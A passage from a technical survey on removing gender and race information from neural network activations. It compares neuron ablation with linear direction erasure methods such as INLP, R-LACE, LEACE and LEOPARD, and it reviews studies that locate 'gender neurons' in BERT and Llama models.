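| Everything except the 50 strong neurons | 9.5 | 93.8% |
| Everything except 50 random neurons (on average) | about 13.3 | about 96.6% |
| Only 25 weak neurons | 0.25 | 59.9% |
| All 1,000, with the mean-difference direction removed | 0 | 50% |

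A refitted probe still predicts gender correctly 93.8% of the time without the 50 strong neurons. Each weak neuron has a ninth of the squared gap of a strong one, but there are 19 times as many weak neurons, so together they contribute more than twice as much to D². The strong neurons look like "gender neurons" because any search based on gaps would rank them first, they predict gender 85.6% of the time by themselves, and deleting them does about ten times as much damage as deleting 50 random neurons.

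An engineer would have to delete all 50 strong neurons and all but 25 of the weak ones to push the best linear probe's accuracy below 60%. Those 975 neurons make up nearly the whole layer.

A frozen probe could make the first ablation look far more successful than it was. If each strong neuron has an average activation of 1, setting all 50 to zero lowers the scores by 15, enough to put nearly everyone below the old threshold and reduce the frozen probe's accuracy to about 50%. Someone who tested only the frozen probe would report that deleting 5% of the neurons had erased gender.

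Removing the mean-difference direction, by contrast, equalises the two groups' averages. Because the groups in this layer have the same spread, their distributions become identical. Each neuron barely changes, with a strong one losing about 0.6% of its variance within a group and a weak one about 0.07%.

### When neurons share their noise

Real neurons are not independent. Photographs of two women differ in lighting, age and pose, and many neurons respond to the same differences. Variation within a group is noise as far as a gender probe is concerned. When neurons share it, simply adding up the squared gaps gives the wrong answer. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a group, and is the same for both groups, the formula becomes:

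$$D^2 = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \sum_i \frac{(\delta\cdot u_i)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The u_i are perpendicular directions along which the noise is uncorrelated, and λ_i is the noise variance along u_i. A gap of a given size counts for more along a direction with less noise. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) uses the same kind of expression to measure how well neurons in a mouse's visual cortex distinguish two nearly identical images.

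Very weak correlations can matter if they line up with the mean difference. Take the 1,000-neuron layer and add a little shared noise along δ, so that Σ = I + δδᵀ/4. No pair of neurons then has a correlation above about 0.02, and no neuron's variance rises by more than about 2%. But D² now becomes:

$$D^2 = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\sum_i g_i^2} + \dfrac{1}{4}}$$

This can never exceed 4, however many neurons the layer has. The probe's accuracy with all 1,000 neurons falls from 96.9% to 81.1%. Its accuracy is 76.7% with only the strong neurons and 79.9% with only the others. Deleting the strong "gender neurons" now lowers accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, because the other neurons carry much of the same information.

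Shared noise can also help a probe. If one neuron has a gap of 0.3, a probe that reads it alone is 56.0% accurate. If a second neuron has no gap but its noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the first's, subtracting it cancels most of the noise and raises accuracy to 85.6%. A search that ranks neurons by their gaps would never pick the second neuron. But that neuron is useless without the first, so the deletion criterion still holds. If every remaining gap is zero, correlations can't raise a probe's accuracy above that of a constant guess.

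Neuroscientists have studied both effects in real brains. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded a few hundred neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. When they shuffled the recordings to break the correlations, the neurons held more information about the direction of movement, so the shared noise had been reducing it. Most neurons carried some of this information, but the researchers estimate that tens of thousands, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands in the area, would hold 95% of it.

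Moosavi and colleagues dispute that information levels off. In recordings of roughly 18,000 to 21,000 neurons from each of five mice, they find that information keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of neurons. In one mouse it grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so deleting a random half would leave about 70% of the information. Both studies therefore describe a code in which losing many neurons removes comparatively little information, although the curve for an artificial network would have to be measured separately.

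### One direction is always enough

The theorem implies that deleting a single direction is always enough to erase a two-group attribute linearly. Scaling the mean difference δ to length 1 gives a direction δ̂, which we can delete from every activation in the same way that Jiang deleted a probe's direction. The new mean difference is δ − (δ·δ̂)δ̂ = 0, so linear guardedness holds. This is called a rank-one edit because it changes the activations along only one direction. It works however many neurons carry the attribute and however the network came to encode it.

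EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the LEACE paper, says that neutralising this direction is necessary as well as sufficient for defeating every linear probe. If a linear edit leaves part of the mean difference intact, a linear probe can still use it. The LEACE method also removes only one direction for two groups, but it chooses the edit that changes the activations least. With k groups, k − 1 directions are always enough, so four race labels need at most three.

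This explains why deleting a probe's own direction often fails, as in Jiang's experiments. When neurons share noise or have unequal amounts of it, the best probe's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which usually points in a different direction from the mean difference δ. Suppose two neurons both have a gap of 2 between the group means, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The probe relies almost entirely on the second neuron. Deleting the probe's direction removes little more than that neuron, and a refitted probe still reaches about 84% accuracy using the first. Deleting the mean-difference direction, which weights the two neurons equally, reduces a refitted probe's accuracy to 50%.

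*Null It Out* (2020), which introduced iterative nullspace projection, argues that deleting one direction is not enough because several directions can each partly capture an attribute. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found that one direction could suffice if they searched for it differently. They used BERT's activations for short biographies, from which a linear probe predicted gender with 99.32% accuracy. Deleting the first direction found by iterative nullspace projection lowered accuracy only to 98.98%. Deleting the single direction found by their own method lowered it to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% from always guessing the more common gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got a similar result on word vectors by removing the mean difference once, where iterative nullspace projection needed 10 to 15 deletions.

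The corollary guarantees that a suitable direction exists for any two-group attribute, so finding one for gender is not evidence of how the network stores it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues nevertheless took their results as evidence that gender occupies a one-dimensional subspace, contrary to the earlier hypothesis that many directions are needed to capture it.

The best linear probe gets 96.9% both on the original 1,000-neuron layer, with independent noise, and on a layer where a single neuron has a gap of √14, about 3.74, and the rest have none. Removing one direction lowers accuracy to 50% in both layers, so it can't show whether gender is encoded in one neuron or a thousand. Deleting neurons can, because deleting the single neuron with a gap lowers accuracy to 50% in the second layer, while deleting any one neuron in the first barely changes it.

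One edit can also work on a network that plainly has two gender directions. Suppose half the texts reveal gender through a name and half through a pronoun, and the network uses a separate neuron for each:

| Text | Before | After removing the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, name | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Man, name | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Woman, pronoun | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Man, pronoun | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

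The average is (0.5, 0.5) for women and (−0.5, −0.5) for men, so the edit removes the direction (1, 1)/√2. This leaves the texts at two points, each with equal numbers of women and men, so no probe can beat 50% on the full set. But a linear probe trained only on the texts with names still separates women from men perfectly.

He and colleagues call this kind of leftover signal conditional leakage and found it in real embeddings. They used LEACE to erase one attribute at a time from embeddings of face photographs, then looked only at photographs with the same value of a second attribute. In all four networks they tested, classifiers could still detect attributes that LEACE had erased.

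## Erasing a direction instead of neurons

Researchers tried elaborate ways to erase gender for several years before Belrose and colleagues proved that removing the mean difference, which takes one line of arithmetic, was enough. The main methods from those years are INLP (2020), R-LACE (2022) and LEACE (2023). Each uses activations labeled by gender or race to compute a fixed linear edit, which also works on new people whose labels are unknown. The methods differ in which direction they delete and how much else they change.

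### INLP: delete the probe's direction and repeat

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common group. With two groups, each round removes one dimension. *Null It Out* proves that each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection.

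The same paper already addresses the leftover signal within subgroups. In some of its experiments on biographies, each round's probe learned only from people in one randomly chosen profession, which pushes the method to hide gender within professions too.

### R-LACE: search for the most damaging deletion

INLP deletes the direction that predicts the attribute best. This may not be the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. R-LACE, by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, searches for the second kind of direction by setting up a game between a probe and a projection:

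$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\;\theta^{\top}P x_n\big)$$

Here x_n is the activation vector of person n, y_n is that person's label, θ holds the probe's weights, and ℓ is the loss. P is a projection that deletes k directions, and the researcher chooses k in advance. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it, so a good P leaves even the best probe with a high loss.

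A projection either keeps a direction or deletes it, so a small step away from one projection usually doesn't produce another. R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") avoids this problem by letting P shrink a direction without deleting it. P can be any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step on θ, then one on P, then moves P to the nearest allowed matrix. In the experiments, the final P was close to a true projection.

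If the loss is squared error, the game has an exact solution. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues prove that the best direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the labels. With two groups, this is a multiple of the difference between the groups' mean activations. INLP would first delete the direction of the best regression weights, which is generally different.

### Why the probe's direction is the wrong one to delete

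When neurons have unequal noise, the best probe and the mean difference point in different directions, as the previous section explained. A two-neuron example shows how much signal each deletion leaves. Suppose two equally common groups have averages that differ by 1 on each neuron, so δ = (1, 1). The noise is independent and normally distributed, with a within-group variance of 1 for the first neuron and 4 for the second.

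The best probe has weights Σ⁻¹δ = (1, 1/4), with less weight on the second neuron because it is noisier. The separation is D² = 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so the probe's accuracy is Φ(√1.25/2), or 71.2%.

Deleting the probe's direction, (4, 1)/√17, leaves only the perpendicular direction, (1, −4)/√17. Along it, the gap between the groups is (1 − 4)/√17 and the noise variance is (1·1 + 16·4)/17. This gives:

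$$D^2=\frac{(-3)^2/17}{65/17}=\frac{9}{65}\approx 0.138$$

A refitted probe therefore still gets 57.4%. Deleting the mean difference leaves the direction (1, −1)/√2, along which the gap is 1 − 1 = 0, and a refitted probe gets 50%. Deleting single neurons does worse than either:

| What is deleted | D² afterwards | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 | 71.2% |
| The noisier neuron | 1 | 69.1% |
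| The quieter neuron | 0.25 | 59.9% |
| The probe's direction | 0.138 | 57.4% |
| The mean difference | 0 | 50% |

After deleting the probe's direction, INLP would need a second round to hide gender, and that round would delete the only direction left, erasing everything the layer encodes. Removing the mean difference hides gender just as well but keeps the difference between the two neurons and whatever it encodes.

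The same thing happens in larger layers. If the probes are perfectly fitted and both groups have the same noise, INLP needs one round for each distinct noise variance among the independent directions along which the groups differ. A BERT embedding has 768 coordinates, so this could mean hundreds of rounds, although in practice the remaining signal becomes too weak to detect before then. The need for many rounds therefore reflects uneven noise more than the number of gender directions in the network.

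### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

*LEACE* replaces the search with a formula:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The symbols mean the following:

- x is one person's activation vector, and E[X] is the average over everyone.
- W is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. Multiplying by W "whitens" the activations, so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated.
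- W⁺ undoes the whitening. (The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which also works if some directions don't vary at all.)
- Σ_XZ is the covariance between the activations and the labels. With two groups, every column is a multiple of the mean difference.
- P projects onto the directions that W Σ_XZ spans, which are the whitened directions that correlate with the labels.

LEACE thus whitens the activations, picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an ordinary inverse, the formula simplifies to:

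$$r(x)=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{w\cdot\delta}\;\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

LEACE uses both directions from the last example. It uses the probe's weights w to estimate how far a person lies towards one group, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference δ. In the two-neuron layer, with activations measured from their averages, LEACE subtracts 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ from both neurons. Ordinary deletion of the mean difference subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ instead, so it removes more of the second neuron's noise along with the gender signal. The average squared change is 2.1 for LEACE and 3.0 for ordinary deletion.

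Among all edits of the form Px + b that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE has the lowest average squared change. This remains true even if changes to one neuron are weighted ten times as heavily as changes to another, because the same formula minimises every distance that comes from an inner product. The average is over the whole dataset, so a particular person's activations may still change a lot.

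An even smaller edit is possible if each person's label is available. Shifting each group's average to the overall average changes the two-neuron layer by only 0.5. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. It is of little use for a hiring system that is supposed to work without access to an applicant's gender.

The difference between LEACE and ordinary deletion also applies to neurons. In an example from the *LEACE* paper, the first neuron is +1 or −1 at random, and the second equals the first plus a gender label of +1 or −1. Setting the second neuron to zero prevents any linear probe from reading gender, with an average squared change of 2. Setting it to the first neuron's value does the same with a change of only 1. Setting it to zero also removes the part unrelated to gender, which the first neuron's value can restore.

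LEACE changes the activations less than ordinary deletion of the mean difference does, but a linear classifier retrained afterwards can do equally well on either version, because both methods make activations identical if they differ only by a multiple of δ and keep all others distinct. The smaller edit matters when the rest of the network stays fixed and has to work with the edited activations.

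The choice of erasure method can greatly affect how well a language model predicts text. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that ignores correlations between neurons. Predicting words only from their overall frequency would give an error of 2.90. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69.

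Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make activations larger. In early experiments, activations at some layers grew until the model produced invalid numbers. Blending the two edits fixed this without losing the guarantee.

### Gender in word vectors and biographies

Researchers tested these methods mostly on two datasets. The first is a set of GloVe vectors, which represent each English word by the same 300 numbers in every context. *Null It Out* took the 150,000 most common words and labelled the 7,500 that leaned furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned furthest towards "she", measured along the line between those two words. Position along a straight line defined the labels, as in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, so a linear probe was 100% accurate before any erasure.

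After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear probe's accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still got 85.0%.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues used R-LACE to bring the linear probe's accuracy close to 50% by deleting a single dimension, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. They also tried an older method that deletes the main directions along which pairs such as "woman" and "man" differ, but deleting up to ten of these had no significant effect on the probe. After R-LACE, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy, and the paper advises using the edited vectors only with linear classifiers.

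Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single deletion of the mean difference changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours than the 35 rounds of INLP did. But INLP did better on a test of gender associations, perhaps because it deleted much more.

The second dataset, Bias in Bios, contains short biographies from the web with labels for gender and profession. Researchers run each biography through BERT and use the embedding to predict the person's profession. INLP had to remove about 100 directions before a linear probe could no longer predict gender, and profession accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.9%. R-LACE had to remove only one, and accuracy fell to 78.9%. Even when R-LACE removed 100 directions, accuracy was 77.3%, so INLP's losses came partly from which directions it removed, not just how many. But in a BERT trained specifically to predict professions, neither method lowered accuracy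 by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also trained BERT against an adversary that tried to predict gender. After training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers predicted gender from the embeddings with more than 99% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same failure with tweets, though it was far less extreme.

Retraining the profession classifier can also undo some of the benefit. For each profession, Belrose and colleagues compared the share of women the classifier identified correctly with the share of men, for example the shares of female and male nurses it recognised as nurses. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after LEACE. Retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average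 embeddings of women and men overall, not within each profession, so the retrained classifier may have used differences that remained within professions.

### What nonlinear probes still find

Groups with equal averages can differ in spread. For example, 300 independent, normally distributed neurons might average 0 in both groups but have a variance of 1 in one group and 1.2 in the other. The best classifier for a single neuron checks whether its activation is far from 0, and is right only 52% of the time. A classifier that uses the sum of all 300 squared activations is right about 87% of the time, while every linear probe remains at chance.

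The two groups' activations can also have the same average and spread but differently shaped distributions. Suppose a neuron is always +1 or −1 for women, with equal probability. For men it is 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both groups have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but a classifier can separate them perfectly by checking whether the activation is ±1.

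Real embeddings contain a strong signal of this general kind. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained neural networks to predict gender from embeddings after applying LEACE. These nonlinear probes were 96.3% accurate on GloVe, where chance is 50%, and 98.6% accurate on Bias in Bios, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. Accuracy on Bias in Bios had been 99.4% before the erasure, so LEACE barely reduced it. But description length rose from 2,700 bits to 15,700, which means that gender had become harder to learn.

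Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used kernels to extend linear erasure to nonlinear probes in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. A kernel measures how similar two activation vectors are, and it implicitly expands each vector into a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of its entries. A linear probe on the longer list is a nonlinear probe on the original activations. The team applied R-LACE to the expanded features and trained a neural network to turn the result back into ordinary activations.

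After linear erasure, a kernel probe could still predict gender from GloVe and BERT with more than 99% accuracy. Kernel erasure protected against probes that used the same kernel, but probes with a different kernel could recover the attribute.

The equal-means theorem explains why, since it also applies to the expanded features. A kernel probe fails only if every feature on its list has the same average for both groups, and features not on the list can still differ. In the example of ±1 for women and 0 or ±2 for men, a probe that uses x and x² gains nothing, because each feature has the same average for women and men. But x⁴ averages 1 for women and 4 for men, so a probe that includes it can tell them apart.

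### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore try to make the two groups' entire distributions match. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

Here a and a′ are the network's activations for two random people from one group, b and b′ are the same for the other group, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. The formula compares similarity within groups to similarity between them. With the Gaussian kernel that LEOPARD uses, it equals zero only if the two groups' activations have identical distributions, in which case no probe could tell the groups apart.

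In practice, the method can only make the discrepancy small on a sample. It also removed strong linear signals poorly, so the better version runs LEACE first. The table shows some results for this version. For GloVe, the last column gives the correlation between the vectors' similarities and people's ratings of how similar the words are. For the other two datasets, it gives accuracy on the embeddings' intended task.

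| Data and edit | Dimensions kept | Nonlinear probe | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, none | 300 | 100.0% | word similarity 0.70 |
| GloVe, LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | word similarity 0.69 |
| GloVe, LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | word similarity 0.64 |
| Biographies, none | 768 | 99.4% | profession 80.0% |
| Biographies, LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | profession 79.8% |
| Biographies, LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | profession 70.1% |
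| Biographies, LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | profession 54.1% |
| Tweets, none | 300 | 88.0% | sentiment 75.8% |
| Tweets, LEACE | 299 | 84.5% | sentiment 75.7% |
| Tweets, LEOPARD | 15 | 57.2% | sentiment 70.2% |

(LEACE removes two dimensions from GloVe because this version of the data has a third category for neutral words.)

Hiding gender in the GloVe vectors required removing more than half of their dimensions but reduced word similarity performance only slightly. In the biographies, bringing the nonlinear probe's accuracy within a point of chance reduced profession accuracy by about a third. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since a person's profession is evidence of their gender.

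The tweets come from the DIAL dataset, where the "race" label records whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English. LEOPARD had to delete 285 of 300 dimensions to reduce the probe's accuracy to 57.2%. Two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, rewrite the activations with a neural network. Both did better here, reducing the probe's accuracy to 53.7% while sentiment accuracy stayed at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest that deleting directions, however well chosen, is a poor way to remove an attribute that the network encodes nonlinearly.

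All these scores come from one family of probes, small neural networks given a fixed amount of training. Given the earlier results with kernels, a score near 50% is only weak evidence that every other probe would fail. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can defeat all nonlinear probes and keep the other information intact without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

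### Choosing between neurons and directions

If the goal is to defeat linear probes, only direction erasure comes with a guarantee. Neither approach offers any general protection against nonlinear probes.

Direction erasure can also change the activations less than deleting neurons does. In the artificial layer of 1,000 neurons from the previous section, deleting the 50 strong neurons causes an average squared change of about 51, compared with 4.5 for removing the mean difference. However, direction erasure slightly alters all 1,000 neurons, while deletion leaves 950 unchanged. An engineer who knows that some neurons are important may prefer an edit that doesn't change them.

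A neuron is easier to interpret than the mean difference because it's part of the network itself. Researchers can look at which texts activate a hidden unit and which words its output vector makes more likely. The mean difference depends on the dataset as well as the network. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women and most of the engineers are men, the mean difference will include part of the difference between nurses and engineers. The same network would have a different "gender direction" on a dataset with balanced professions.

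Both approaches need some information about who belongs to which group. A neuron search can start from a few dozen pairs of prompts, as Martra and colleagues' method does. Direction erasure usually needs many labelled examples that resemble the data it will be used on. Without them it can fail, as it did on GloVe with hand-picked word pairs.

The number of labels matters because the mean difference has to be estimated. With n labelled people per group, the estimate's total squared error in the 1,000-neuron layer is about 2,000/n, while the true mean difference has a squared length of 14. If an engineer deletes a direction estimated from 100 people per group, a probe trained on plenty of new data will still be about 92% accurate. With 10,000 people per group, the probe will be about 59% accurate.

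## Gender and race neurons in language models

Researchers who report gender or race neurons in language models usually test them by ablating them and checking what the model writes. Veloso and Schütze, You and colleagues, and *The Devil is in the Neurons* all do this with hidden units of MLP blocks, and none trains a new probe on the remaining activations. Klein and colleagues did retrain a classifier on a Dutch BERT, but they had dropped only dimension 211 of its final layer, not a set of hidden units.

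There is therefore little direct evidence on whether gender or race can still be decoded after the neurons are ablated. The output experiments give some indirect evidence, and one shows that gender information remains.

### Neurons behind a biased guess

Much of this work builds on *The Devil is in the Neurons*, which studies BERT, RoBERTa and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text written to counter stereotypes. The models had to complete sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is". The search then scored every hidden unit by how much it contributes to the gap between two answers, here "female" and "male":

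$$\mathrm{IG}^2(w)=w\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\big|P(d_1\mid\alpha w)-P(d_2\mid\alpha w)\big|}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here w is the unit's normal activation, d₁ and d₂ are the two answers, and α raises the activation from zero to its normal value, in practice in 20 steps. The team classed every unit with at least a fifth of the top score as a "social bias neuron" and set it to zero.

In BERT, this method selected an average of 1.09 hidden units for gender and 14.57 for ethnicity, out of 36,864. The team zeroed such neurons and tested the models on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. BERT's rate fell from 56.9% to 52.8%, and RoBERTa's from 62.5% to 57.4%. Both models still rated meaningful sentences as more likely than nonsense about as often as before.

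In one test on FairBERTa, zeroing the gender neurons for negative adjectives shrank the gap between "female" and "male" by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Doing the same to equal numbers of random neurons had little effect. The gender neurons therefore influence the model's guess, but zeroing them left more than three quarters of the gap.

However, a sentence about a lonely person contains no information about that person's gender, so a gender probe would have nothing to recover from these prompts, with or without the neurons. The experiment shows which neurons bias the model's default guess about gender. A model could lose that bias and still encode whether a text is about a woman or a man. Testing whether it does requires texts in which the gender is known.

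### What happens to "sister" when the gender neurons are gone

Veloso and Schütze's benchmark, GKnow, separates what they call factual prompts, in which a word determines the gender ("The sister is nice, isn't"), from prompts in which only a stereotype suggests it ("The nurse is nice, isn't").

The hidden units of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7b, were ranked by gradient attribution. The prompts asked for the gender of stereotyped people, such as a "nurturing person", because someone trying to remove bias would use prompts like these. The top 10 or top 50 units were then ablated. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 hidden units, so 50 is about one in 9,000.

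They scored the models by comparing the probabilities of three answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". The table shows the results for 50 neurons. The two middle columns give the expected answer's average share of the probability, and the last gives the percentage of factual prompts for which the model preferred the correct gender.

| Model and ablation | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts | Correct on factual prompts |
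|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 67.7% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Llama, zeros | 47.0% | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Llama, averages | 61.5% | 88.2% | 98.9% |
| Olmo, none | 63.7% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| Olmo, zeros | 56.3% | 82.8% | 93.4% |
| Olmo, averages | 49.8% | 57.5% | 73.1% |

Zeroing 50 random units in Llama changed the probabilities by at most 0.02 percentage points. There is no such control for Olmo.

Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypes and factual gender are entangled, and that ablation is an unreliable way to remove bias. In a further control that supports this, they zeroed the top 50 units in Llama that ranked highly only for the stereotype prompts. The probabilities on both kinds of prompt moved by only 0.3 points, so the damage in the main experiment came mostly from units that the two kinds of prompt share.

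They also warn that a bias benchmark can hide this damage. On StereoSet, zeroing the 50 neurons made Llama slightly less likely to choose the stereotype, which looks like an improvement, though the change in probability was not statistically significant. The damage did appear on DiFair, a benchmark that includes sentences with clear gender cues. On those sentences, the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words fell from 45.6 points to 15.3.

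Replacing the 50 neurons' activations with zeros did over three times as much damage to factual answers in Llama as replacing them with averages, while in Olmo averages did over four times as much damage as zeros. Both methods set each neuron to a constant, so they delete exactly the same information. The difference must come from how the rest of the network reacts to the new values, which makes it hard to use the output to measure what the neurons contained.

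### The model's own answers as a probe

The last column of the table shows that some gender information survives. With its 50 top gender neurons set to zero, Llama still chose the correct gender for 89.6% of the factual prompts. Always choosing the same gender would be right about half the time if the test prompts, like the training prompts, are split evenly between the genders.

A model computes its answer from its last layer, so gender must still be present there. For the pronoun prompts, the calculation is itself a linear probe:

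$$\log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}=(u_{\text{she}}-u_{\text{he}})\cdot h$$

Here h is the list of activations entering the output layer, and u_she and u_he are the output layer's weights for the two words. Nobody retrained these weights after the ablation, so this is a frozen probe, and its failure would be only weak evidence that the information is gone. But if it succeeds, the information is there, and a refitted linear probe could do at least as well by using the same weights.

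Linear probes can still read gender from the final layer of Llama and Olmo after this ablation. When averages replace the 50 neurons in Llama, the output layer reads gender almost perfectly. When averages replace the neurons in Olmo, only 73.1% of the answers are correct. A refitted probe might do much better, but this experiment can't show that.

The correct answers don't show whether the other hidden units in an ablated layer also carry gender, because the word "sister" is still in the prompt and attention in later layers can copy gender from it to the end of the sentence. Someone would have to train a probe on those units to find out.

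### Neurons that affect the answer but hold no gender

A neuron can also change a model's answers about gender without holding any information about gender. Yu and Ananiadou (2025) give the clearest case in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, where they trace how Llama-7B completes "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a".

They looked for two kinds of neurons: hidden units of MLP blocks and the intermediate numbers inside attention heads. Some of the neurons they found distinguish the two prompts. One attention neuron in layer 18 has an activation of −0.41 for the nurse and 0.38 for the guard. A positive activation makes words such as "himself" and "gentleman" more likely, and a negative one does the same for "herself" and "actress". A hidden unit in layer 20, which makes "herself" and "mother" more likely, has an activation of 1.09 for the nurse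 and −0.03 for the guard.

But the search also ranked two neurons in layer 2 among the ten most important for gender bias. These neurons respond to the start token, a marker that comes before every text. When Yu and Ananiadou set both to zero, the model's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. They therefore call these two neurons "general neurons".

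In this type of model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the start token, so its activations are the same whether the sentence goes on to describe a nurse or a guard. The mean difference at the start token is therefore exactly zero, and no probe, linear or otherwise, could use its activations to tell the sentences apart. A search for gender bias still ranked the two units near the top.

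An improved bias score can be misleading, because an edit that breaks a model also stops it from favouring either gender. One simple method zeroes the 50 hidden units with the largest activations. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, it reduced the bias score on a dataset of paired gendered sentences from 1.16 to 0.13, the best score of any method tested on that model. But accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, fell from 77.8% to 50.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

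Yu and Ananiadou propose a more careful method. It starts with 150 candidate neurons, excludes those that act at the start token, and uses trial ablations to choose 50 that affect gender bias but not arithmetic. Editing these left the models' general abilities almost unchanged, but most of the bias remained. The score on the paired sentences fell from 0.95 to 0.81 in Llama-7B and from 1.16 to 1.05 in Vicuna.

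Some of the neurons that Veloso and Schütze list seem to encode grammar more than gender. They call a neuron interpretable if a gendered term is among the ten words it promotes most or the ten it suppresses most. One such neuron in layer 30 of Llama has "his" and "himself" at one end of its ranking and "He" and "he" at the other. All four words are masculine, but the two pairs differ in their role in the sentence.

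Their analysis of Olmo's word choices also fits this explanation. They zeroed the top five units for predicting pronouns and looked at the model's ten most likely next words for each prompt. Personal pronouns fell from 308 appearances to 130, while basic verb forms rose from 232 to 344. The ablation made Olmo less likely to produce any pronoun, which would lower its score on a pronoun test even if its activations separated women from men as well as before.

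### Different searches find different neurons

A set of neurons can account for all of a layer's gender information only if the search found every neuron that carries some of it. The sets found by different searches only partly overlap, which suggests that the searches miss many of these neurons.

Veloso and Schütze compared the top 100 hidden units for different tasks. For stereotyped subjects, the lists for predicting a pronoun and for predicting a word such as "female" shared only 9 units in Llama and 22 in Olmo. Zeroing all 100 of Llama's units for one of these tasks would therefore leave 91 of the top 100 for the other. The type of evidence mattered less than the task. For predicting the gender word, the lists for stereotyped subjects and for nouns such as "sister" shared 57 units in Llama and 76 in Olmo.

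*The Devil is in the Neurons* reports even less overlap for ethnicity. When the groups or the type of adjective in the prompt changed, the sets of roughly 15 neurons found in BERT shared only 0.34 neurons on average. The neurons for Black and White people with negative adjectives are almost entirely different from those for other groups, or for the same groups with positive adjectives. When only the wording of the prompt changed, about 11 neurons stayed the same. The paper takes this as a sign that the search is accurate, and it does show that the result isn't an accident of phrasing. Each ablation removes only one of these small sets, so a race probe could still use the others.

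The searches also found gender neurons in different parts of the network. The interpretable gender neurons that Veloso and Schütze list for Llama are all in layers 23 to 30. But in the chat version of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, You and colleagues found 47% of the gender neurons in the first 6 of 32 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 78%.

The search methods probably explain much of this. You et al. compared activations on feminine, masculine and neutral sentences. In their main dataset, each sentence contained a gendered or neutral noun and a matching pronoun, and the early layers have the most direct access to those words. Gradient attribution instead looks for units that affect the next word, many of which are near the output. Neither search is wrong, but it would be hard to call either result the location of gender in Llama.

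### What a cutoff leaves behind

You and colleagues require a neuron to pass several thresholds. One uses Cohen's d, which is the gap between two average activations measured in standard deviations:

$$d_g=\frac{\mu_g-\mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}$$

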